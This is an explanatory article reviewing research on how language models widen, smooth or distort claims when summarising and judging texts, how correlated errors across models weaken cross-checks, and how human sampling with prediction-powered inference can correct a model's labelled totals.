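A change of tense matters if readers interpret it differently. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) gave 18 research conclusions to 192 laypeople, 240 people with postgraduate degrees, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each conclusion had an unqualified version ("Statins reduce the risk…"), a past-tense version and a version with a hedge such as "might". Readers rated how widely each conclusion applied, from 1 ("only to the people studied") to 5 ("all people").

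Across all groups combined, the past tense lowered that rating by 0.36 points and hedging lowered it by 0.30. The changes that Peters and Chin-Yee counted therefore affect how readers understand a result, though only modestly on average.

The groups' ratings differed at least as much when the wording was identical. The next table shows how far each group's ratings of the unqualified claims were from laypeople's.

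| Reader | How widely the claim applies | How credible it is |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

Even when a summary copies a scientist's sentence word for word, lay readers will tend to take it more broadly than other scientists would. Adding "in this trial" would help them more than keeping the exact wording.

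Peters and colleagues also asked which wording would best report a statistically significant result of medium size. Only 6% of people chose the unqualified "XYZ is an effective treatment", while 64% chose the same claim with "This study suggests that" in front. ChatGPT-5 chose the unqualified version 52% of the time, often on the grounds that it was clear and direct. DeepSeek, like most people, chose "This study suggests" (56% of the time), even though it rated unqualified claims as the most widely applicable of all. A model's ratings of claims are therefore a poor guide to how it would word them. The study counted each of 50 chats per model as a participant, but chats with one model are much more alike than people are.

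### Research reports by models of 2026

We found no study that directly repeats the 2025 summary study with current models. The closest test is *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026), which examined systems that search the web, collect documents and write a long report with citations. A claim is *smoothed* if the cited documents partly support it but it is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole justifies.

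To measure this, one language model extracts the main conclusions from a report. For each conclusion, a "support agent" searches the cited documents for supporting evidence, and a "skeptic agent" searches them for limits and contrary results. A model then sorts this evidence by topic, and a judge model scores the conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). A score of 3 or more means the conclusion is materially smoothed.

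On the largest of four sets of questions, 27% of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions scored 3 or more, compared with 52% of Claude Opus 5.5's and 93% of Gemini Deep Research's. One claim that got the worst score was that a technique "fundamentally resolves" the problem of training a model on data that differs between hospitals or firms. The evidence showed that the technique reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

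These shares are probably too high. One of two human annotators scored 73 claims with the same instructions and agreed with only 62% of the judge's scores of 3 or more. The two annotators gave identical scores on 58% of the claims, so people don't agree on exactly where smoothing begins either.

The team also tested two remedies on the same questions: adding an instruction to match the strength of claims to the evidence, and including the full text of the cited documents in the prompt.

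| Conclusions scored 3 or more | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instruction | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instruction | 12% | 25% |

Asking the models to take care helped here, and it helped most when they were given the full evidence. Such requests therefore don't always backfire. This is consistent with the 2025 result, which came from different models, a different task and a different instruction.

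The gain from full documents also suggests that some smoothing happens because the system never processed the relevant text. Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited, and Sonnet 5 only 2%. Luna worked mostly from search extracts, typically about 585 characters long, which would seldom include a qualification from page six of a paper. A better reader would have made the same mistake with the same extract, so this fault is different from misreading.

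### The same care needs, described differently

Widened claims are fairly easy to spot because the wording changes in regular ways. Shifts in emphasis are harder to measure, since two summaries can both be accurate but select different facts from the same record. Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics addressed this problem in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025). He took the care records of 617 older people from a London council, made a copy of each with the person's gender swapped, and had models summarise both versions. The care needs were the same in each pair, so a consistent difference between the summaries had to come from the gender.

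Google's Gemma, a 2024 model, described men's health problems more directly than women's and played down women's needs more often. Given the same record for a man and a woman, it described the man as having a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility, and the woman as independent and able to look after herself despite her limitations. Llama 3, also from 2024, showed no such difference.

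Either summary might pass a check for false statements, but a council that allocates care by need could give the man more help. Rickman's design doesn't need a human summary for comparison, which avoids arguments about whose emphasis is correct. But it can't show whether social workers would do better, and they might well describe men and women differently too. The contrast between two models from the same year suggests that language models don't inevitably produce this bias, so a council could test for it before choosing one.

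### News answers and their sources

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested news answers in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. That figure combines different kinds of fault, although it spread widely as a measure of how often assistants misrepresent the news.

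Sourcing was the most common serious problem, affecting 31% of answers. For example, an answer might give no source or link to a page that didn't support the claim, though an answer with no link may still have the story right. Sourcing problems also include misattribution. If an answer presents a minister's claim as fact, or credits a broadcaster with something it never reported, readers will trust the claim too much or blame the wrong organisation.

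The EBU and BBC found major accuracy problems in 20% of the assistants' answers. These included invented details and out-of-date information, neither of which is a misreading of a text. An assistant that names last year's office holder may not have retrieved a newer article. Misreadings make up an unknown share of that 20%, and the EBU and BBC couldn't easily isolate them because the assistants answered general questions instead of all summarising the same article.

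Peters and Chin-Yee cite an earlier BBC test of how often assistants misrepresented the news they were summarising. The rates were 15% for ChatGPT, 17% for Perplexity, 27% for Copilot and 34% for Gemini. All four products have changed since, so the figures are useful mainly for showing how much the choice of assistant mattered.

### A regulator's blind comparison

In early 2024, ASIC, Australia's corporate regulator, ran a small trial comparing human and machine summaries of five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. ASIC staff wrote one set, and Llama 2 70B, set up by Amazon Web Services, produced the other. The summaries had to pick out recommendations, calls for more regulation and references to ASIC. Assessors who didn't know which summaries came from the machine gave the human ones 81% of the available points and the machine's 47%. They found the machine's summaries often missed nuance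 and emphasis, and thought staff might have to go back to the original documents anyway.

The trial covered one model and five documents, with only a few weeks to improve the prompts, and Meta had already released Llama 3 by the time the results became public. Part of the task was to give page references, which tests finding text more than understanding it. The result therefore shows that ASIC was right not to rely on that system, but it doesn't show how a current model would perform. A newer model wouldn't necessarily be better in every respect. In the study of medical abstracts, Llama 2 widened claims less often than Llama 3.3.

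### Scores that miss the meaning

ASIC's method requires people to read every summary, so developers usually score summaries automatically. One common method compares embeddings of the summary with embeddings of the source or of a human summary. But a summary that keeps the topic and most of the words can score well even if it leaves out the point a reader needed.

Perez, Bhaduri and Chadha (2026), in *Simulating Meaning, Nevermore! Introducing ICR*, compared such scores with human analysis. They used five sets of survey comments about work. For each set, human analysts and two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Amazon's Nova Pro, condensed the comments into three themes with short descriptions. The researchers then listed the concepts in each output and compared them with the human analysis of the comments. Their score is the share of correct decisions about which concepts belong:

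$$\text{ICR}=\frac{TP+TN}{TP+FP+TN+FN}$$

*TP* is the number of concepts correctly included, *FP* the number wrongly added, *FN* the number missed and *TN* the number correctly left out. A summary that includes three of the four expected concepts and adds one unsupported one scores 3/5, or 0.6.

| Comments in the set | People | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nova Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
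| 100 | 0.86 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| 200 | 0.96 | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| 400 | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 800 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.76 |

On the set of 100 comments, Sonnet scored about 0.9 on two standard similarity measures, higher than the people did. It scored only 0.35 on concepts, so a developer who saw only the similarity scores would have chosen the summary that missed most of what the analysts found.

The gap between people and models is less convincing than the gap between the two kinds of score. The expected concepts came from human analysis, which gave the human summaries a large advantage. Another team of analysts might have chosen other themes from the same comments and scored well below 0.93. The study had no second team, so it can't separate the models' mistakes from reasonable differences in reading. Both models are also well behind current ones.

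A language model used as a judge can assess more than shared vocabulary, but it may still give higher scores to literal wording. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, asked five models to interpret remarks from interviews with maths teachers, conveying in one sentence what the speaker was trying to express. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the interpretations, and trained human raters scored a sample of 60.

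The largest disagreements between people and the judge went both ways. When an interviewer exclaimed "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot", one model wrote that the interviewer was astonished. People gave this 4.89 out of 5 on average, but the judge gave it 2 for faithfulness because the remark did not explicitly state astonishment. A model interpreted another remark, "Mmm, for math teacher. Yeah, okay", as the speaker describing extensive experience as an educator. People gave that 2.22, while the judge gave it 5.

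The scoring criteria explain part of this. Amazon's evaluation service defines faithfulness as staying within the provided context, while the human raters assessed whether the sentence captured the speaker's intention. A judge using the human raters' criteria might have scored the first interpretation higher. Those criteria still wouldn't justify the second score, since the remark doesn't mention long experience.

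The judge was more useful for ruling out weak models. The judge and the people ranked the same two of the five models lowest, although people preferred GPT-5.1 overall and the judge preferred Qwen 3. Han and colleagues therefore recommend using a judge to discard poor models and people to choose among the rest. With only five models, the agreement on the lowest two could be luck, and one of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, often stopped mid-sentence, an easy fault to detect.

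### How errors pass from one stage to the next

Scientific claims can start to widen before a language model summarises them. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B rate the strength of the main claim in different parts of journal articles. Outside the social sciences and humanities, claims tended to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion section. The same model rated both sections, so any tendency to read claims more broadly than scientists do should largely cancel out.

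A model that summarises only the abstract therefore starts from the stronger version and may broaden it again. A layperson will then probably read it more broadly than a scientist would. If each of three stages in this chain keeps a qualification 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the qualification reaches the last reader only 73% of the time (0.9³). A later stage that can consult the original text can restore what an earlier one dropped, which is one reason full documents helped the research systems.

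The same thing can happen when a machine labels documents for search. In *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments* (Mohtadi, Roitero and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o wrote summaries of up to 80 or 120 tokens. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B then judged relevance from either the summary or the full document, while the human assessors had judged the full documents. The table shows how often each reader gave the lowest and highest of four relevance labels on the TREC 2024 collection.

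| Reader and text | Not relevant | Highest label |
|---|---|---|
| Human assessors, full document | 37% | 9% |
| GPT-4o, full document | 21% | 3% |
| GPT-4o, 80-token summary | 26% | 5% |
| GPT-4o, 120-token summary | 26% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, full document | 21% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 80-token summary | 13% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 120-token summary | 36% | 11% |

Summaries brought GPT-4o's totals a little closer to the human ones, but hardly changed its agreement with the assessors on individual labels. Weighted kappa, which penalises larger disagreements more, was 0.49 with full documents and 0.49 to 0.50 with summaries. Llama was much less stable. It rejected 13% of the documents when given the shorter summaries and 36% when given the longer ones, although the documents were the same and the summaries differed in length by at most about 40 tokens.

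GPT-4o's rankings of search systems also stayed close to the human rankings when it used summaries instead of full documents. On the TREC collections from 2019 and 2020, Kendall's tau with the human rankings was 0.89 and 0.94 respectively with full documents, and between 0.91 and 0.94 with summaries. The order near the top changed more. On an overlap measure that gives the best systems extra weight, agreement with the human ranking for 2020 fell from 0.79 with full documents to 0.70 with summaries.

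These rankings are weaker support for using summaries than they seem, because they cover only the collections where summarising was least likely to do harm. Passages in the 2019 and 2020 collections are already short, and using summaries reduced the total input for the 2019 judgements only from 3.2 to 3.1 million tokens, so the summaries can't have removed much. In the 2024 collection, documents average about 363 tokens and summaries cut the input by over 40%, but Mohtadi and colleagues had no search systems to rank.

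Their summaries were also written without the search query. A general summary of a long page about tenancies might keep the sections on rent and deposits but drop the rule that tenants who gave notice before 1 March do not have to pay the cleaning fee. If the query asked who pays that fee, a judge could correctly label the summary irrelevant, and the page would get the wrong label because its full text answers the question. Showing the summarising model the query should help, but the model would have to process the full document again for every new query, which would remove most of the saving.

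## Do different models misread in the same way?

One safeguard against a model's misreadings is to run a second model on the same texts and have a person check those on which the two disagree. This works well only if the two models' errors are independent. Suppose two models each answer a yes-or-no question about 1,000 texts, and each gets 100 wrong. If their errors are independent, the second model will be wrong on 10% of the texts the first got wrong, so both will be wrong on 10 texts, or 1% of the total. If they share 60% of their errors, both will be wrong on 60 texts, or 6%.

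| | Independent errors | 60% of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 860 |
| One right, one wrong | 180 | 80 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 60 |
| Error rate where they agree | 1.2% | 6.5% |

A person who checks the texts on which the two models disagree will catch 90 of the first model's 100 mistakes if the models' errors are independent, but only 40 if the models tend to make the same errors. The models also agree more often in the second case (92% of the time instead of 82%), so the results look more reassuring even though the check catches fewer mistakes.

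The *error correlation* measures this overlap. If each model is wrong on a share *p* of the texts and both are wrong on a share *p*<sub>12</sub>, it is

$$\rho=\frac{p_{12}-p^2}{p(1-p)}$$

It is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. Sharing 60% of errors gives (0.06 − 0.01)/0.09, or about 0.56.

### Agreement on wrong answers

Two good models will often agree because both are right, so *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. (The 60% in the table measures how often both models are wrong, whether or not they chose the same answer.) On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per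 question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random picking.

Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, tended to make more similar mistakes. Pairs of more accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found that similarity between models rose with accuracy. Their measure of similarity corrects for chance in the same way as Cohen's kappa. Observed agreement is how often two models would agree if each drew its answers from the probabilities it gives the options. Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree if they spread their wrong answers evenly. The team sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Harder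 questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

Goel and colleagues also found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. Using a judge from a different model family may therefore not remove the bias.

Both studies assume that wrong answers are equally plausible, which they seldom are. As Kim and colleagues point out, some wrong answers are closer to the right one, and better models may choose those more often. If a question had only one plausible wrong answer, people who got it wrong would tend to agree too, but neither study compared the models with people who got the same questions wrong.

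### Nine models, about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, does include a human comparison. Nine models from seven families labelled texts from ChaosNLI, the collection with 100 human labels for each item, and Kohli counted a model as wrong if it disagreed with the human majority. A standard formula from survey statistics converts the average error correlation among *n* judges into the number of independent judges they are worth:

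$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

On the main set of 1,000 texts, the average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. All nine gave the same label to 319 texts, and that label differed from the human majority's on 9.1% of them. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02% of the texts they all agreed on. Where all nine models were wrong, about half of their errors were to label a text a contradiction when most people did not.

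By the same formula, ten human labels counted as between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, depending on the dataset. The comparison is somewhat biased in people's favour because Kohli drew the labels at random from the 100 for each text, which removes the effect of any habits that particular people share across texts.

Some of the models' "errors" must also be reasonable minority readings, since competent people often disagree about these texts. But the models were worth only 2.7 votes even on texts where at least 80% of people chose the same label. Asking the models to reason before answering made their errors more alike, raising the correlation to 0.46.

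*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer models on a different task, choosing the better of two chatbot answers. On 400 pairs with a reference label, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time. Their error correlation was 0.56, the same as in the invented example. Two of them made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, so when one was wrong, another was also wrong about 60% of the time. Together, the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges.

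Using models from several companies did little to reduce shared errors. Across six leading models, the average error correlation was 0.42 for models from different providers and 0.40 for three Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07. Adding five small models to the six leading ones doubled the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but small models also make many more mistakes. A majority vote of all eleven was right on 91.5% of the pairs, compared with 93.3% for a vote of just GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. On a second dataset, about the safety of answers, the mixed group did better, with 71.3% compared with 68.0%.

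### What people and models highlight

Unlike these tests, the question of which sentences in an article matter most has no answer key. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) compares models with people who had highlighted web pages for their own purposes, without instructions or pay. The data are 2,523 sets of highlights on 120 documents. By default, the platform doesn't show people what others have highlighted, so the sets should be mostly independent.

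Eighteen models from 11 companies ranked every sentence in each document by importance. The researchers compared the top fifth of each ranking with equally large sets of human highlights, leaving out people who had highlighted too little.

Two people who both highlight early, short sentences will agree to some extent whatever the sentences say. To remove this effect, the researchers measured *excess agreement*. For two sets *A* and *B* of *b* sentences each,

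$$\text{excess}(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|-\mathbb{E}\,|A'\cap B'|}{b}$$

The first term in the numerator is the number of sentences the two sets have in common. *A*′ and *B*′ are made by replacing each sentence in the original sets with a random one of similar length and position in the document. The second term is the average overlap between such random sets. A score of 0 means no agreement beyond what position and length would produce. Comparisons with randomly chosen sentences scored within 0.006 of 0, so the correction seems to work.

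The median document had 70 sentences, of which each person or model chose 14:

| Pair | Sentences shared | Expected from position and length | Excess agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 4.1 | 3.5 | +0.040 |
| GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 | 8.7 | 5.9 | +0.203 |

Two people therefore share about 4 of their 14 sentences, and these two models share about 9. Roughly half of that difference arises because the models choose sentences with more similar positions and lengths. The excess score leaves out this similarity, although it is also a way the models select alike.

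GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 are closer than most pairs, as these other scores show:

| Comparison | Excess agreement |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with itself on a second run | +0.272 |
| GPT-4o with itself on a second run | +0.101 |
| Median of all 153 pairs of models | +0.093 |
| Median pair of small models | +0.041 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with people (the best model) | +0.047 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 come from rival companies, yet they agree with each other twice as much as GPT-4o agrees with itself. Small models, however, are no more alike than people are. Older methods that picked sentences without a language model hardly agreed with each other at all, so two methods don't agree simply because both are automatic.

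No model detectably agreed with people more than another person did. Gemini 3.1 Pro's agreement with people was +0.047, which is within the margin of error of the +0.040 between people. Four models tested later, GPT-5.5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, scored between +0.029 and +0.042 with people, but their median agreement with leading models from the original test was +0.224.

The best of these models agree with a person about as well as another person does, so they meet the standard that defenders of machine reading propose. But that standard tests one model at a time. Replacing ten readers with ten leading models would lose much of the variety in what the readers select, even though replacing just one reader with GPT-5.6 Sol might change little.

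The size of the gap is uncertain, partly because the models and the people had different tasks. The models ranked sentences by importance, while a person might highlight a joke or a useful address. In a smaller test, when one model was told to predict what readers would highlight instead of choosing the most important sentences, it agreed with its earlier choices 39% as much as when the instruction stayed the same. People's differing goals could therefore explain some of their disagreement.

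The comparison also used each model's top choices but a random selection of each person's highlights, because highlights have no order of importance. When Nakayashiki and Watanabe applied the same random selection to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, the two models' agreement fell from +0.203 to +0.122, which halved the gap between models and people. The same proportional drop would bring the median pair of models to about +0.056, not far above the human figure. The finding that models agree with each other more than people do seems solid for leading models, but less so for the typical pair.

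The work is a preprint, and both researchers work at Glasp, whose platform supplied the highlights. They openly report two faulty versions of the formula and the withdrawal of their conclusion that more capable models agree more with each other but not with people. In fact, both kinds of agreement were about three times as high for the 2026 models as for those from 2024, though the newer models were also more often large and proprietary. Independent researchers still need to repeat the study with readers from outside Glasp.

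### Could the models be converging on the right answer?

If two models choose the same sentences and two people don't, the models may simply be better at finding what matters. A question usually has many wrong answers and few right ones, so better readers should agree more often.

With an answer key, researchers can tell when models agree on a wrong answer rather than the right one, but only if the key is correct. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that newer tests had inherited mistakes from older ones. These newer tests include MMLU-Pro, one of the two tests that Goel and colleagues used. The paper also found questions with no single best answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that all 37 models it examined got the same 160 MMLU-Pro questions wrong, and a faulty key might explain some of those.

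A few mistakes in the answer key can greatly inflate the measured error correlation between very accurate models. Suppose the key is wrong on 5% of yes-or-no questions, and two models are each really wrong on 3%, independently. Each model will appear to be wrong on about 8%, and their errors will appear to have a correlation of about 0.59. Hossain and colleagues measured a similar correlation, 0.56, for the leading models, so their figure may be too high. They found that deliberately reversing up to 10% of the labels barely changed the correlation, but they tested this on small models that were wrong more than a third of the time, so a few bad labels made little difference.

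Numerical estimates give a better test. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 small models make rough estimates of quantities with known values. The models tended to miss in the same direction on the same questions, with error correlations of about 0.64 to 0.67 on measures that limit the influence of extreme cases. If their errors had been independent, averaging the models would have reduced the error almost fourfold, but on the main set of questions it hardly reduced it. An audit flagged 5.5% of the answers in the key as possibly wrong, but removing those questions changed the models' average error by only about 5%. These models were clearly not converging on the truth, though the result may not hold for larger ones.

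Forecasts seem to avoid the problem of a faulty key, since they are checked against actual events. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini over 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for people in earlier research. Some of that correlation may come from sensible forecasts of unpredictable events, because forecasting errors also include luck. If two excellent forecasters both give an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, both are off by 70 points in the same direction.

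The test of an insurance policy's ordinary meaning is a survey of how people read it. If most people read the policy differently, models that agree with each other are still wrong, no matter how many there are.

Highlights offer no such test. No model agreed with people more than people agree with each other, and Nakayashiki and Watanabe say this rules out the possibility that the models are converging on the truth. That follows only if the truth is what people highlight. If hurried readers often miss the most important sentences, the models could all be finding those sentences without agreeing any better with the readers. Researchers could give people only the selected sentences and see which selection helps them answer questions about the article. But the result would depend on the questions, and choosing them means deciding in advance what matters.

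### One algorithm for many decisions

Shared errors have wider effects when many organisations rely on the same algorithm, a situation called *algorithmic monoculture*. One unexpected fault could affect all of them at once, which is the usual worry. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that monoculture can also make decisions worse when nothing unusual happens, even if the algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces.

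In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or a shared algorithm, then hires the highest-ranked candidate still available. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice. If the second firm uses its own evaluator instead, it may get that evaluator's first choice, a candidate the other firm overlooked.

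That independent opinion is valuable if

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\pi_1-\pi_2\mid \pi_1\ne\sigma_1\right]>0$$

where π<sub>1</sub> and π<sub>2</sub> are the true values of the candidates ranked first and second by one evaluator, and σ<sub>1</sub> is the value of the candidate ranked first by another, equally accurate one. In words, when two evaluators disagree about the best candidate, each one's first choice is still better on average than that evaluator's second choice.

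The proof also requires that the firm hiring second does better when its competitor uses a less accurate ranking, because that leaves better candidates behind. When both conditions hold, at some levels of accuracy each firm gains by using the algorithm whatever the other does, but both would hire better people on average if neither used it.

The loss is about 4% in one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, and it disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough. They stress that the harm isn't inevitable, and some standard models of ranking don't produce it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), which calculates the largest possible loss in a related hiring market, concludes that there is no grave risk to overall welfare there.

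Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with real CVs and 20 language models. Firms did best when they used the latest models. These models made more similar errors than models picked at random, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

Some applicants can lose out even when firms get good results. In another simulation, 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. When every firm used a different model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had chosen at random, only about 0.3% would have got none. A good evaluator would presumably have rejected some of the 20% too. But an applicant whose CV is misread by one model will gain little by applying elsewhere if the other firms' models make the same mistake.

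## Detecting divergence and correcting for it

Different models often make the same mistakes, so an institution can't rely on a second model to find the texts the first one misread. People also have to read some of the texts, though usually only a small share.

In an invented example, a city council proposes that private landlords pay for a licence, and 10,000 people send in responses. A language model labels 40% of the responses "opposed" and the rest "not opposed".

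### Sampling and the human baseline

The council should first decide which output it will act on. If councillors have promised to redesign the scheme when more than 35% of the responses oppose it, the share opposed is what matters. The number of objections the model missed would matter more if staff planned to write back to every objector. The council should also finalise the model and the prompt now, before anyone sees the human labels.

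Staff then draw 500 responses at random from all 10,000 rather than taking the first 500 to arrive, because people who reply early may differ from those who reply late. Three people label each response without seeing the model's labels or each other's.

The human baseline is how well the readers agree with each other. If their agreement is very low, the problem may be the question. For example, someone who writes "Fine, but not at £900" opposes the fee but not the licence, and the readers need a rule for such responses. For outputs such as highlighted sentences, the excess-agreement score can replace kappa.

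Taking the majority of the three readers as the human label, the council gets these results:

| | Machine: opposed | Machine: not opposed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: opposed | 145 | 20 | 165 |
| People: not opposed | 60 | 275 | 335 |
| Total | 205 | 295 | 500 |

The machine and the people agree on 84% of the responses, and kappa is 0.66. But most of the disagreements are in the same direction, so the machine's total is eight points too high. A split as uneven as 60 to 20 would occur by chance only about once in 100,000 times.

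Reading the 60 responses might show the cause. Perhaps many of them say something like "Please don't let landlords add this to our rent", which people read as a request about the details but the model classifies as opposition.

### The alternative annotator test

Kappa has no natural pass mark. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, offer a test that gives a yes or no. It needs at least three people and 50 to 100 texts:

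1. Leave out one person, say Ana.
2. For each text, work out what share of the other people chose the machine's label and what share chose Ana's.
3. Count how often the machine did at least as well as Ana, and how often Ana did at least as well as the machine. Ties count for both.
4. Test whether the machine's rate is higher than Ana's rate minus an allowance, ε, which reflects the machine's lower cost.
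5. Repeat this for each person, correcting for the number of tests. The machine passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose the machine does better than Ana on 14 of 100 responses, Ana does better on 16, and they tie on 70. Ties count for both, so their rates are 0.84 and 0.86. Calderon and colleagues used an allowance of 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts, whose time costs more. At 0.2 the machine easily wins against Ana. At 0.1 it doesn't, because with only 100 responses the true gap could be larger than 0.1. The same labels can pass or fail depending on the allowance, so the council has to choose it in advance. The allowance also means that a machine somewhat worse than the people can pass.

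With models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, at least one model passed on nine of ten datasets. Within one dataset, of skin lesion photographs, every model tested passed on questions about colour but did poorly on questions about shape, so a pass applies only to the specific question the readers answered.

Calderon and colleagues prove that a machine gets the best possible score on the test by always giving the majority's answer. That suits a council that needs one total, but the test won't show when the output leaves out a reading shared by 45% of people.

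The test also requires the same people to label every text, which is hard to arrange if fifty volunteers each read a few responses. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. The method draws three human labels for each text, replaces one with the machine's, and compares agreement within the two sets of three. It repeats this on many random resamples of the texts. The machine passes if the swap very probably raises disagreement by less than 10%.

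Researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Of 201 model-dataset pairings, 71 passed with a prompt that asked for reasoning first. The number rose to 95 when each model could use its best prompt, though trying several prompts gives a model more chances to pass by luck. The task mattered more than the model. Every model passed the restaurant-review sentiment task. On a dataset about loneliness, people agreed almost perfectly, at 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but swapping in one machine label lowered agreement to 0.61 at best.

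One dataset, a set of photographs, has known right answers, so the team could use it to check the test. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, eight passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test works where people are mostly right.

The test is less reliable when people hardly agree. In simulations, a machine that guessed at random sometimes passed once human agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues advise using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. A model can also pass overall but fail with one group of readers. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed overall, but three of them failed against the labels of Latinx annotators. Only Gemma 3 12B passed in all 13 demographic groups. A council could run the test separately with tenants and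 with landlords as readers.

### Correcting the total

A failed test doesn't make the machine's labels worthless. The 500 human readings show by how much the machine overstates opposition, and the council can subtract that from the machine's total. *Prediction-powered inference* does this. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, write the estimate of an average as

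$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}f(\tilde X_i)-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f(X_i)-Y_i\bigr)$$

Here *f* is the machine's label (1 for "opposed", 0 for "not opposed"), *Y* is the human label, *N* is the total number of responses (10,000) and *n* is the number that people read (500). For the council this gives 40 − (41 − 33) = 32%.

The 95% margin of error depends on how much the machine's mistakes vary:

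$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

The difference *f* − *Y* is 1 for the 60 responses that only the machine labelled opposed, −1 for the 20 that only people labelled that way, and 0 for the rest. Its variance is 80/500 − 0.08² = 0.1536. The variance of the machine's labels is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The margin is therefore 1.96 × √(0.1536/500 + 0.24/10,000), or 3.6 percentage points.

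| Method | Share opposed | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Machine labels, uncorrected | 40% | 1.0 |
| Human sample alone | 33% | 4.1 |
| Machine labels, corrected | 32% | 3.6 |

The uncorrected figure has the smallest margin of error, but it is almost certainly wrong, because that margin accounts only for chance and not for the machine's bias towards "opposed". With the correction, the 500 human readings give an estimate about as precise as 670 would without the machine. The gain is modest, and a better model would increase it. If the machine and the people had disagreed on only 20 responses, the corrected figure's margin would be about 2 points.

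The estimate of 32% is below the 35% at which councillors promised to redesign the scheme, but its range, 28.4% to 35.6%, includes 35%. Councillors should have another 500 responses read before deciding. If the rates stayed the same, the margin would shrink to 2.6 points and the whole range would be below 35%.

The formula treats the 10,000 responses as a sample from some larger population. If the council wants to know only about the responses it received, the second term under the square root drops out and the margin is about 3.4 points. Neither figure measures the views of residents who didn't write in.

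The idea is older than language models. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that survey statisticians already call this estimate of an average the difference estimator. Social scientists often use the name *design-based* inference, because the result is valid thanks to the way researchers drew the sample and not thanks to the model's accuracy. The method does assume three things:

- The 500 responses are a random draw from the same pool as the rest. If a campaign group sends in 3,000 identical letters after staff draw the sample, the correction no longer applies.
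- The model has learned nothing from the 500 human labels, and nobody has adjusted the prompt to fit them.
- The human labels are right. If the readers lean one way, the correction moves the total towards their mistake.

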